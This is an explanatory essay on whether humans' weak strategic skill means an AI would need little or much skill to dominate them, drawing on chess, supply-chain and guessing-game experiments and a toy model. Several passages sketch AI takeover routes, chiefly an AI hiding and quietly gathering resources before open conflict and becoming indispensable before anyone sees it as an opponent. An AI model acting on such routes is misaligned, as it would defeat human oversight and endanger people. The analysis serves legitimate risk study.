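# Whether weak human strategy lowers or raises the bar for AI strategic dominance

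## Why does it matter for AI whether humans are good strategists?

An old question in AI safety, the study of how advanced AI might cause harm and how to prevent it, is whether an AI could take control of the world from humans by planning better than they do. The best-known treatment is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom observed that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and argued that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine far more intelligent than people.

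Such a machine might use several abilities to get there. *Superintelligence 8*, researcher Katja Grace's chapter summary for a reading group on the book, lists six that Bostrom called superpowers: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Strategizing is the ability to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition. An AI has this superpower only if it strategizes substantially better than the rest of civilization combined, so out-planning any one general or prime minister would not be enough.

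Strategy means choosing and revising a course of action toward a goal when others respond and the outcome is uncertain. A shopkeeper deciding whether to cut prices faces a strategic choice, because the shop across the road might cut its prices too. Adding up the day's takings requires care but not strategy, because the total doesn't depend on how anyone else responds.

Humans are an awkward test case for Bostrom's worry because they dominate the planet even though, by many measures, they plan badly. People draw opposite lessons about AI from this.

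### From the chessboard to the world

The argument has four steps, and the first concerns games. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. As Scientific American recounts, Deep Blue won through sheer computing power, whereas AlphaZero, which DeepMind built some two decades later, taught itself and reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a blog post by titotal, gives ratings of about 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14 and 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. These are Elo ratings, and the difference between two of them predicts the score between the players. Carlsen could expect about two points from a hundred games against Stockfish, though the estimate is crude for so wide a gap.

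Some people take these results as a sign of what superior strategy would do outside games. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine as capable as people across most mental work) to an amateur facing a grandmaster. He sees no point in working out the details of the fight, since the weaker side cannot expect to win. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, sums up the general claim behind such comparisons: a system with enough intelligence relative to other systems will have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination, and will determine the fate of the world.

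The objection is that AlphaZero's training has no counterpart in war, politics or business. AlphaZero practised in a simulator, a fast and accurate copy of the game in which mistakes had no real consequences. The rules never changed, and every game ended in a clear result the program could learn from. Barak and Edelman point out in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that a program can also go back to an earlier position and try a different move. A government whose invasion goes badly cannot return to the situation before the war and try sanctions instead. In chess and Go, both players also see the whole board. Quanta Magazine (2018) quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling games "a very, very unusual thing", and contrasted this full view of the board with diagnosing an illness or negotiating a deal.

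Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-reward method behind AlphaZero. Two of its leading researchers, Silver and Sutton (2025), predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that new agents will acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience. But they concede that the agents that mastered games worked in simulations, with closed problems and precisely defined rewards, and did not move on to real-world problems.

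The reply is that humans had no simulator either. Early humans could not rerun a failed hunt or a lost feud, and no scoreboard told them which customs worked. They still came to dominate other species, which Bostrom attributes to a slightly expanded set of mental functions. If he is right, intelligence can win control of the real world without perfect practice, and a machine with more of it might do the same. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objected that brains had grown much more before humans appeared without a comparable gain in power, and suggested that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

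The answer to the reply is that humans are mediocre strategists, so their dominance may show little about strategic skill. Bostrom himself has a low opinion of human intelligence in general. In *Science AMA series*, an online question session, he suggested thinking of humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", which filled the niche because it got there first.

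Suppose that the answer is correct and humans really do plan badly. Two conclusions are then on offer, and they are opposites.

One view is that weak human strategy lowers the bar, meaning the level of strategic skill an AI would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans. If humans took over the planet despite being poor strategists, then taking over must not require good strategy, and a machine could find much better strategies than ours. An AI that plans modestly better than humans could then dominate them.

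The other possibility is that the bar is high, perhaps too high for strategic skill alone to clear. If humans took over the planet despite being poor strategists, something besides strategy must have made this possible, such as their numbers, institutions and the time they had. An AI without those advantages would gain little from being a better strategist.

### Skill, resources and headroom

Both conclusions depend on distinguishing an agent's strategic skill from its information and resources. Strategic skill is how good the agent's choices are, given what it knows and has. A poker player can play well by folding a hopeless hand early and still lose the chips already in the pot, or can make a foolish bet and win by luck on the last card.

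Resources are everything besides skill that helps an agent win, such as numbers, money, weapons, allies, institutions, stored knowledge and time. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds less obvious ones, including social standing and evident trustworthiness. Chess handicaps, called odds, show the difference between skill and resources. As a child, titotal had no chance against a father who played in tournaments, so the father would start without his queen. This reduced his resources but not his skill, and the child began to win some games.

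The return to skill in a contest is how much the chance of winning rises when skill rises and resources stay the same. It is zero in a lottery, because choosing numbers carefully doesn't make a ticket more likely to win. It is very large in chess when both players start with equal pieces. Running a shop falls somewhere between the two. A shrewd owner does better than a careless one on the same street, but perhaps not better than a careless one with ten times the money.

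Headroom is the distance between human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has almost none, because a careful child can draw against any machine. Grace gives the fork as another example. Most of its value comes from having prongs on a handle, and she estimates that existing forks are 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could add little. Multiplication had a great deal of headroom before calculators existed, because people can hold only a few digits in their heads.

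People can have plenty of room to improve at a task and still gain very little by improving. Grace guesses that people who calculate quickly in their heads buy cheaper groceries but make large financial choices no better than anyone else, since anyone can use a calculator for a big decision. Strategy could be like mental arithmetic in this way, or it could be like chess, where improving makes more difference. Knowing that humans are far from the best possible strategy would show that there is room to improve, but not how much improving would gain.

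### Weak compared with what?

People who call human strategy weak often don't say what they are comparing it with. A home cook may be the best on the street, much worse than a great chef, and good enough to feed a family.

Humans may be flawed planners, but they planned better than rivals such as wolves and gorillas. Comparison with rivals can be a poor measure of ability, though. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a parable about a town chess player who counts himself among the game's top tier, where he thinks nobody has the right to look down on anybody else. He has beaten his neighbours, but he can't tell from that how much better a stranger might be.

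Even a champion may be weak compared with the best possible play. As one commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* wrote, "Dominant doesn't mean perfect." Stockfish beats every human opponent, yet another comment there describes composed chess problems a couple of hundred moves deep that people can solve, because every move is forced, but computers can't, because there are too many branching possibilities. People who call humans mediocre strategists in the argument about AI usually need this comparison with the best possible play, because their claim is about how much room there is to improve on human strategy.

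It also matters how much skill the task demands. Modest skill is enough for a draw at noughts and crosses, but in some situations no amount of skill is enough to win. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* describes a chess game in which a superintelligence has only its king and pawns and loses to an ordinary player with a full set of pieces, even though no one could play its side much better.

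Humans could therefore be strong strategists compared with other animals and weak ones compared with the best possible strategy. Whether they were strong or weak for the task of dominating a planet depends on how much of that task was strategy. The low-bar conclusion assumes that much of it was, while the high-bar conclusion assumes that success depended mostly on other things.

### Dominance by a species, a state or one agent

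Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough to "enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes this definition, then narrows it to having an effective counter to every possible move by one's opponents. Something similar happens near the end of a game of Monopoly, when one player owns hotels on most of the board and hardly any roll can save the others.

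How capable an AI must be to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on the owner's rivals. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose now. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise says that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but none over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind.

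Dominating human society also takes more capability than destroying it. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for the lower threshold, a lead sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI might have such a lead and still be far from able to rule.

It also matters who dominates. Humans dominate gorillas as a species, through the actions of billions of people over many generations. Those people were mostly pursuing other aims and often fighting one another, and no single person directs the result.

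A state, by comparison, is a single actor that already has an army, a treasury and allies. Much of the writing on AI and world power concerns states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which sufficiently advanced AI would give the leading actor new weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks that might completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* gives much better strategic decision-making as another possible route to dominance. The usual historical comparison is the United States just after the Second World War, when it alone had atomic bombs. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), the reading group's discussion of Bostrom's preceding chapter, participants disagreed about whether that monopoly would have been enough to dominate the world. Grace thought it plausible, but added that the United States was already a large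 fraction of the world and that any small group would have found the same thing hard.

One agent, whether a person, a company or an AI system, usually starts with far less. One estimate from the same discussion was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this requirement too strong, because controlling a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. The four-step argument doesn't account for this difference in scale when it uses evidence about the human species to reach a conclusion that is often about a single AI system.

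## How far does human strategy fall short of good play?

It is hard to judge how badly people plan without knowing what good planning would have achieved, and for most real decisions nobody knows that. A shop that raised its prices, for example, can't see what it would have sold at the old ones. Researchers have therefore turned to small games where they can calculate a good strategy, or at least find one that does much better than the players did.

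### The beer game

In the beer game, a teaching exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), four people run a supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. They share a single goal, to keep the chain's total cost as low as possible.

Each simulated week, every player takes in the beer that has arrived, ships what the customer down the line has ordered, and decides how much to order from the supplier up the line. The factory decides how much to brew instead. Players pay 50 cents a week for each case in stock and a dollar a week for each case they owe but can't ship. An order takes at least three weeks to arrive, and longer if the supplier has run out. Only the retailer sees what the public is buying, and the players may not discuss their plans.

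At the start of the game, each player has 12 cases in stock and customers buy four cases a week. The only outside change comes in week 5, when customers begin buying eight cases a week, which they do until the game ends.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987), a working paper that *Management Science* published in 1989, drew on four dozen of these games and kept the 11 with reliable records. The 44 players were business executives and MIT students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates. Each put a dollar into a pot that went to the team with the lowest costs.

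The game is too complex for anyone to work out the optimal strategy, so Sterman compared the human teams with a computer that played all four positions by a simple ordering rule. The rule used only the information that a person in each position would have, and Sterman searched for the settings that gave the lowest cost. The teams' costs were on average ten times higher. Perfect play would cost no more than the rule, so the gap between the teams and perfect play was at least tenfold. But some of that gap is due to hindsight, because Sterman found the best settings by simulating the same game, while the players had no warning of the jump in demand.

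The rule also shows where the money went. In simplified form it is:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order)

Here α is how much of a shortfall the player tries to correct at once, and β is how much of the beer already on its way the player takes into account. A player with a β of 1 counts all of it, while one with a β of 0 ignores each order until it arrives. The best value of β was 1. When Sterman fitted the rule to the players' orders, their average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds of the beer on its way.

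The mistake grew as it moved up the chain. A retailer who ran short ordered extra, the wholesaler then ran short and ordered even more, and by the time the shortage reached the factory, its orders peaked at 32 cases a week on average, while the public was still buying eight. Then all the beer arrived, and stocks piled up that nobody could sell. One factory manager ignored all the beer on order and raised orders from 4 cases to 50 when the distributor's rose from 4 to 20. A factory manager on another team counted all the beer on order, and that factory's orders swung less than those of the distributor it supplied.

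Most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, the majority drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases and then collapsed. Many thought that better demand forecasts would have saved them. But even a perfect forecast won't help a manager who keeps forgetting about orders that haven't arrived yet.

Later work supports this diagnosis. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information* (2006), Croson and Donohue told all the players how likely each level of demand was, and orders still swung more widely farther up the supply chain. Letting players see one another's inventories reduced the swings but did not remove them, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

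### AI agents in the same game

If people play the beer game so badly, an AI should be able to do much better. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put language models in all four positions and compared their costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. They report that the best AI setup had costs 80% below the human average.

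| Who played the 20-week game | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Student teams, average | 3,207 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| Best student team | 695.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, average | 7,093 |
| GPT-5 mini, average | 2,142 |
| Small Qwen model, average | 728 |
| Small Qwen model with extra help, average | 652 |

The human average is a poor guide to how people usually played. Four of the 11 teams ran up costs above 4,700, which pulled the average to nearly twice the median. Long and colleagues excluded a twelfth game, with a cost of 208,920, as an anomaly. Seven of the 11 teams beat GPT-5 mini's average, and the best team slightly beat the small Qwen model's average without help. The setup that cost 652 also had a spending cap and a feed of current customer demand, which the ordinary rules don't give human players.

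The best agents had a large advantage over a typical team but almost none over the best team. Older models did worse than people, and GPT-4o mini's costs were more than twice the human average. The agents also had some very bad runs. In a longer, 25-week game with the same demand every time, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 but reached 8,644 in its worst run.

Long and colleagues trained the Qwen model on simulated games with invented demand, rewarding it for lower costs. Its average cost in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952. The best student team at that length had spent 1,582.5, so even a good human team evidently left much room for improvement. But the model relied on a simulator, as AlphaZero did, and it also needed experience from the whole chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, the chain performed worse than it had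 with no training.

A stronger model doesn't guarantee a better result either. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, from the company Happily.ai, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's flagship, handed each position's decision to a separate sub-agent. Over 32 weeks, the AI chain's costs were 2.6 times those of human teams. This appears to be a single run by one company, so it is weak evidence about the model, but it fits the finding that coordination between the positions matters a lot.

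### Guessing what others will guess

The four players in the beer game are on the same side, but many strategic problems require predicting what rivals will do. A guessing game isolates this skill. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists call it a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition described by John Maynard Keynes in which readers had to pick the faces that other readers would find prettiest.

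If you expect the others to pick at random, you expect an average of about 50, so your best pick is two-thirds of that, or 33. If you expect them to reason this way too, your best pick is 22. Further steps give 15, then 10, and so on towards zero. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero, meaning that no player could then do better by changing only their own choice.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this version with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about $13 a round. The average first guess was 36.7, and nobody picked zero. Most guesses clustered around the numbers that one or two steps of reasoning would produce.

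By the standard of equilibrium, this is a failure of logic. But two-thirds of the average guess of 36.7 is about 25, so a perfect logician who picked zero would have lost to someone who stopped after two steps. About a quarter of Nagel's players chose numbers close to 25, which was nearly the best choice against that group. Players also adapted, and by the fourth round the median guess in each group had fallen to between 3 and 10, although they still seemed to reason only about two steps down from the previous round's average.

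Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, turned the idea of steps into a model that applies to many games. Players at step 0 choose at random. Players at step 1 choose the best reply to step 0, and players at step 2 choose the best reply to a mixture of steps 0 and 1. Everyone assumes that the others think less far than they do. The share of players at step *k* follows a Poisson distribution:

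f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of reasoning steps. A value of 1.5 fits the results of many games fairly well. It implies that about 22% of players don't reason about the others at all, 33% take one step, 25% take two, and fewer than one in five go further. In the guessing game, a step 2 player would expect an average of 40 from the players who take fewer steps and pick about 27.

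Status doesn't seem to help much. Camerer and colleagues list an average guess of 37.9 for a group of 20 chief executives, close to the 37.0 of a group of 80-year-olds and higher than the 32.5 of American high-school students. Portfolio managers averaged 24.3 and game theorists 19.1. These averages don't rank the groups by intelligence, because a clever person who expects naive opponents should guess high. Stakes also matter. In one comparison, raising them from $1 to $4 at least doubled the estimated number of steps of reasoning. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from people not wanting to think hard for a small prize.

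### Chimpanzees in a game of matching

The most embarrassing comparison for humans comes from an even simpler game. Two players each press left or right on a touchscreen. The Matcher wins if both press the same side, and the Mismatcher wins if they press different sides. A player who becomes predictable will lose to an opponent who notices.

Suppose the prizes are unequal, and the Matcher earns four units for a match on the left but only one for a match on the right. If the Mismatcher chose each side half the time, the Matcher would always go left, and the Mismatcher could then win every round by going right. Play is stable only when the Mismatcher goes right 80% of the time. A match on the left is then worth four times as much but is a quarter as likely, so the Matcher has no reason to prefer either side. Oddly, changing the Matcher's prizes should change the Mismatcher's behaviour but not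 the Matcher's.

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had chimpanzees play three versions of the game for food. The Mismatchers chose right 50%, 73% and 79% of the time, close to the equilibrium rates of 50%, 75% and 80%. Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou in Guinea, played only the third version. Their choices were about 13 percentage points away from equilibrium on average, compared with two for the chimpanzees.

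The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but they remained closer to equilibrium than the people when Martin and colleagues used only their first 400, the same number as the people played. It is harder to correct for the fact that the chimpanzees played against their own mothers or offspring and had experience with touchscreens. The evidence that they learned faster from their opponents excludes the quarter of their sessions in which a chimpanzee strongly favoured one side of the screen. A player who strays from equilibrium in this game loses nothing unless the opponent notices and adjusts. People were easier to exploit than chimpanzees, but they would not necessarily have lost by a wide margin.

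### Starting a war

The players in these games had little to lose. Going to war, by contrast, is one of the most serious strategic decisions, and the state that starts a war can usually choose its opponent and timing. If leaders chose well, one might expect the states that start wars to win most of them.

Studies of how often states win the wars they start have had mixed results. In the 2010 book *Why Nations Fight*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that states won only about half of the wars they started, among wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers. In a 1994 study of great-power wars since 1495, Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray found that in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, the side that started a war was more likely to win it.

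Losing a war does not prove that starting it was a mistake, so a success rate of about half may reflect better judgment than it seems to. A state with a 60% chance of victory will still lose four times in ten, and a state with only a 40% chance can be right to attack if it expects its position to get worse every year. The list of wars also leaves out many of the easiest victories, because a country that is sure to lose will often give in to a threat. The wars that do happen therefore tend to be the ones whose outcome was in doubt.

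Equally, a strong state can win a war it was foolish to start. Win rates depend on luck and the size of the armies as well as the quality of the decision, so they are a much weaker measure of strategic skill than the beer game. Still, they make it hard to argue that leaders become reliably good strategists as soon as the stakes are high.

### What the games leave out

There is a good case that laboratory games make people look worse than they are, because they take away things people normally rely on. Sterman's players could not talk to agree on a plan, and a two-minute conversation might have prevented most of the damage. The people who played against one another in Martin's study could not talk either. The researchers point out that this deprived humans of an extraordinary ability, and they expect people to outperform other species in games that require cooperation.

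The players were also beginners. A session of the beer game lasts about 90 minutes, while a real purchasing manager has years of practice and a computer that tracks every delivery. Sterman did not believe that real managers forget what they have ordered.

Yet he found the same pattern in the American economy. Between 1947 and 1987, production varied more in industries further from the consumer, and most in raw materials. He attributed this to firms knowing their own orders but not those of their competitors. In commercial construction, for example, developers can see that offices are scarce but not how many their competitors are about to build. Experience and record-keeping may correct an individual's mistakes but still leave these swings in the market.

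People can also coordinate surprisingly well without talking. In a market entry game, each player decides whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. If there are 12 players and room for four, entrants do well when no more than four enter, but would have been better off staying out when more do. Nobody knows what the others will choose, yet the number who enter closely follows the market's capacity, even the first time people play. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote of his own early trials that "to a psychologist, it looks like magic." Camerer and colleagues explain the result with the same shallow reasoning that fails in the guessing game. People who think one step further than the rest enter when they expect too few others to enter, and stay out when they expect too many. A step or two of reasoning brings the number of entrants close to the market's capacity, though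 too many people still enter small markets and too few enter large ones.

The evidence supports the claim that humans are weak strategists compared with the best possible play. In small, unfamiliar games where good play is known, typical people fall well short of it, sometimes by a factor of ten, though the best people may come much closer. There is little support for the idea that humans are worse strategists than other animals, since the chimpanzees' advantage comes from one narrow game played without language. The evidence also can't show whether human strategy was weak for dominating a planet, because none of these games resembles that task.

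## What follows from the fact that weak strategists came to dominate?

People are weak strategists compared with the best possible play, yet they dominate the planet. Without further premises, these two facts don't establish whether the bar for AI dominance is low or high. How clever an AI would need to be is still an open question. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage would take.

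### The argument for a lower bar

In full, the argument that weak human strategy lowers the bar goes like this:

1. Humans are poor strategists compared with the best possible play, so an AI could be better.
2. Humans came to dominate the planet all the same.
3. They did so because they were somewhat better strategists than other animals.
4. A lead in strategy would count for as much against humans as it did against other animals.
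5. Therefore, an AI that was somewhat better at strategy than humans could dominate them.

Bostrom's remark about the "stupidest possible biological species" supports the claim that an AI could be a better strategist than humans. Brains evolve slowly, so the first species to start a civilization was probably only just clever enough to do so. Civilization then grew so quickly that evolution has had little time to improve on those brains. Bostrom writes that in early prehistory humanity took about a million years to raise its output enough to feed another million people. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and the world economy now grows by that much every ninety minutes.

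The remark gives much less support to the claim that more skill brings more power. Civilization could have required a minimum level of intelligence without further intelligence bringing proportionally more power. Similarly, a child must be a certain height to reach a biscuit tin, but a child twice as tall doesn't get twice as many biscuits.

People who expect extra skill to keep helping often cite the world's complexity. In the comments on titotal's chess post, one reader argued that skill matters more when there are more possible moves, and that chess has more than noughts and crosses while the physical world has vastly more than chess. The reader suggested that a human in "the game of Real Life" is like a four-year-old who is playing their third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. Another reader concluded that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive.

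The comparison with a child doesn't quite support that conclusion. A grandmaster would crush the four-year-old, but a slightly better five-year-old might not, because both children would keep losing pieces by accident. If humans are far from perfect play, an AI has room to build a large lead, but it doesn't follow that a small lead would be enough.

Another objection in the same discussion was that the real world is much less predictable than a chessboard. Someone far cleverer than a meteorologist would still struggle to forecast the weather on a day one year from now any better. Better judgement improves results on average over many decisions, but a struggle for world domination might happen only once. Plans also need a wide margin for error to survive surprises, and an agent with few resources has fewer such plans to choose from.

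The readers also argued over the example of the Chinese government, which had far more money than OpenAI but couldn't match its language models at the time. This seems to show skill beating money, but the reply was that China had not put all its money into language models. A rich opponent is much easier to beat when it is busy with other things than when it is trying to win.

### The argument for a higher bar

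The opposite argument starts from the same two facts:

1. Humans came to dominate the planet.
2. Humans are poor strategists.
3. Poor strategists do not win by strategy, so something else did the work, such as numbers, institutions, stored knowledge or time.
4. An AI would start with much less of these than humans have.
5. Therefore, better strategy alone would win an AI little.

Many animals have not gained power over others through their intelligence. Grace points out that elephants do not rule gnats and don't obviously control their surroundings any better. Grace also doubts that, in general, a cleverer side will gain control over time from an opponent that starts with more of everything else, and knows of no theoretical reason to expect it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes human power to technology instead. It argues that people today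 are "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors before technology because of the tools and knowledge that have built up since, not because of any biological difference.

The argument's weak point is the claim that poor strategists do not win by strategy. A poor chess player can beat a worse one by playing better chess. The argument works only if humans' strategic lead over other animals was too small to explain their dominance.

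Humans did not start out with most of their resources. People had to learn to grow crops before there were enough of them to fill a city. If skill produced many of these resources, an AI with enough skill might produce its own, given time.

Both arguments also assume that humans have won. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, accepts that humans are ecologically dominant but argues that people judge success by what intelligence is good at producing, such as technology and control of the environment. Horseshoe crabs would be far ahead if the test were how long a lineage lasts, since they have survived for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. But the worry about AI concerns who controls whom, and horseshoe crabs have survived this long while controlling very little.

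### An illustrative model

A simple model shows why the human case can't settle the matter. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the chance of winning a contest depends on skill and resources like this:

log-odds of winning = a × (skill gap) + b × log(resource ratio)

Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are zero in an even contest and positive for the favourite. The skill gap is one side's lead in strategic skill, in arbitrary units. The resource ratio is that side's resources divided by its opponent's. Its logarithm is 3 for a side with about 20 times as much as its opponent, 0 when the two are equal, and −3 for a side with about a twentieth as much. The number a measures how much skill matters, and b measures how much resources matter.

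In a hypothetical example, humans have a skill gap of 3 over other animals and a log resource ratio of 3. An AI has a skill gap of 1 over humans and a log resource ratio of −3, making it somewhat more skilful but with only a twentieth of humanity's resources.

| | Skill-heavy | Balanced | Resource-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (weight on skill) | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| b (weight on resources) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
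| Humans' log-odds against other animals | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| AI's log-odds against humans | +0.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 |
| AI's chance of winning | 62% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Skill gap the AI needs for an even chance | 0.75 | 3 | 12 |

All three versions make humans the favourites by about 1,800 to one, so they explain human dominance equally well. But the AI is a slight favourite in the skill-heavy version and has almost no chance in the resource-heavy one. For an even chance, it needs a skill gap 16 times larger in the resource-heavy version than in the skill-heavy one.

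This is because humans had the advantage in both skill and resources. From their victory we can infer only that 3a + 3b = 7.5, which holds for any a and b that add up to 2.5. A second case of the same kind wouldn't help. If a species on another planet had a skill gap of 6 and a log resource ratio of 6, we would get the same equation from its victory, with both sides doubled.

To distinguish the skill-heavy version from the resource-heavy one, we need contests in which the more skilful side had fewer resources, as in handicap chess. A side with a skill gap of 3 and a log resource ratio of −3 would win 99% of the time in the first version and 1% of the time in the second, so even a few such contests would be informative.

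The model also assumes that we know how likely humans were to win, but we know only that they won once, which could have happened at odds of 1,800 to one or at even odds.

More seriously, the model fixes each side's resources in advance. One of titotal's readers argued that a clever agent with few resources wouldn't start a fight, but would make alliances, hide and gather resources in secret. If an AI matched humanity's resources before any open conflict, its log resource ratio would be 0, and its chance of winning would be 88% in the skill-heavy version and 62% even in the resource-heavy one. So someone who thinks resources decide most contests could still worry about AI if they expect it to acquire resources before anyone stops it.

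### Weak compared with perfect play, or with rivals?

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "weak". If humans are weak compared with the best possible play, an AI has plenty of room to be more skilled than they are, and the skill gap could exceed 1. With a gap of 5, the AI would almost certainly win in the skill-heavy version, and its chance in the resource-heavy version would rise from 0.4% to 3%. This room doesn't change how much skill an AI needs, but it lowers the bar in practice by making it more likely that some AI could have that much.

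The resource-heavy version requires a skill gap of 12, four times the lead that humans had over other animals. Whether so large a gap is possible is disputed. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) compared a supercomputer to an elephant and people to mice. He also argued that running faster only saves time, since a machine that runs a tenth as fast can do the same work in ten times as long.

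The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, disagreed. Its *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that the gap between an AI and humans needn't resemble any gap between mammals, because machines could improve in ways that evolution would have struggled to produce. Scientists who thought a million times faster than humans could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. That speed would matter a great deal against an opponent who won't wait. But much of this advantage is in time, which is a resource in the model, so it is only partly evidence about what better strategy would achieve.

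Humans may instead be weaker than their rivals, or not much stronger. Suppose their skill gap over other animals was only 0.5 instead of 3, and their log-odds were still 7.5. If a stays at 2, b has to rise from 0.5 to about 2.2 to explain the victory. The AI's chance then falls from 62% to about 1%. A small lead over rivals therefore raises the bar for AI, because it suggests that humans won mainly through resources.

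We can avoid this conclusion only by making skill extraordinarily important. If b stays at 0.5, a has to be 12, and an AI with a skill gap of 1 is almost certain to win. Some people believe something like this when they say that slightly better brains let humans dominate the planet. They see the small size of that lead over other animals as a reason to fear AI more.

Knowing what the slightly better brains were better at would help us choose between these explanations. Grace suggests that humans may differ from other primates partly in ways that help with communication. Better communication lets people share and accumulate discoveries, which adds to their resources without making any individual a better strategist.

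The chimpanzees' success in the matching game gives this suggestion some support. Martin and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that human brains lost some of their ability to track an opponent's choices as language developed. They also note that young chimpanzees keep practising competition, while human children shift to cooperative play between the ages of two and four. But they call their conclusion tentative.

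### Arriving first and taking over

Bostrom's remark also raises a problem for the low-bar argument. If humans filled the niche of a technological species because they got there first, they didn't have to push anyone else out of it. An AI would have to displace humans, much as a second shop in a village has to win customers from one that already knows them and can cut its prices.

Gorillas never realised that they were losing control of the planet, and couldn't have organised a response if they had. Humans can notice a threat, warn one another and act together. titotal points out that a hostile AI discovered early might still depend on humans for electricity and servers, and that its intelligence would be little help against a missile heading for its server farm.

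Organised resistance would add another term, −c, to the model. For humans, c was probably close to zero, although other human species already used tools and fire in some of the places humans reached. Human success is therefore almost no evidence of how large c would be for an AI. If c were 3, the AI's chance in the skill-heavy version would fall from 62% to 8%.

Incumbents do sometimes lose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI to an invasive species. Developers design AI systems to do things that humans do, so AI and humans would occupy the same niche, unlike predators and prey. When an invasive species has large advantages over a native one, the native species tends to end up with a smaller role, if it survives.

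Invasions also provide many separate cases to study, whereas the rise of humans is a single case. Biologists have used them to study whether animals with large brains for their body size are more likely to establish themselves in a new place. *Smart Moves*, a study of amphibians and reptiles that people had moved to new regions, accounted for how many animals were released, which makes it a rough test of brains against numbers. Larger brains were associated with greater success in six of seven regions, but in three of those six the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. In the seventh region, Australasia, larger brains were associated with less success.

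The evidence from birds is also mixed. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* cites earlier studies in which large brains helped birds and mammals that people had introduced to new regions. But among 121 bird families, those with larger brains were no more likely to have species living on islands. Small-brained pigeons and rails are common colonizers, as are large-brained crows and parrots. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* includes a simple analysis of parrots in the continental United States, which found no sign that brain size affected which species began to breed there. The only factor that clearly mattered was how long ago people had first introduced each species.

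These studies don't show how easily an AI could displace humans, because a frog can breed in a new country without taking it over, and brain size is a crude measure of skill. They do suggest that cleverness helps newcomers in some places but not in others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small advantage is generally decisive.

Human society might also be easier to displace than it looks. Another of titotal's readers had studied institutions such as the US Federal Reserve and thought them badly designed and probably easy to bring down. In this reader's view, civilization has survived because no inhuman opponent has ever tried to destroy it. The reader cited Operation Bernhard, Nazi Germany's scheme to forge British banknotes, and believed it could have wrecked the economy if the Germans had taken it further.

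Someone replied that people can rewrite the rules of their society when they need to. The British government could have issued a more secure banknote and used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes to what they had been a couple of years earlier. This reply is convincing for an attack that a government can recognise. It is less reassuring about an AI that does useful work for years, because people may not see it as an opponent until their economy depends on it.

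## Did humans rise through skill or through numbers, institutions and time?

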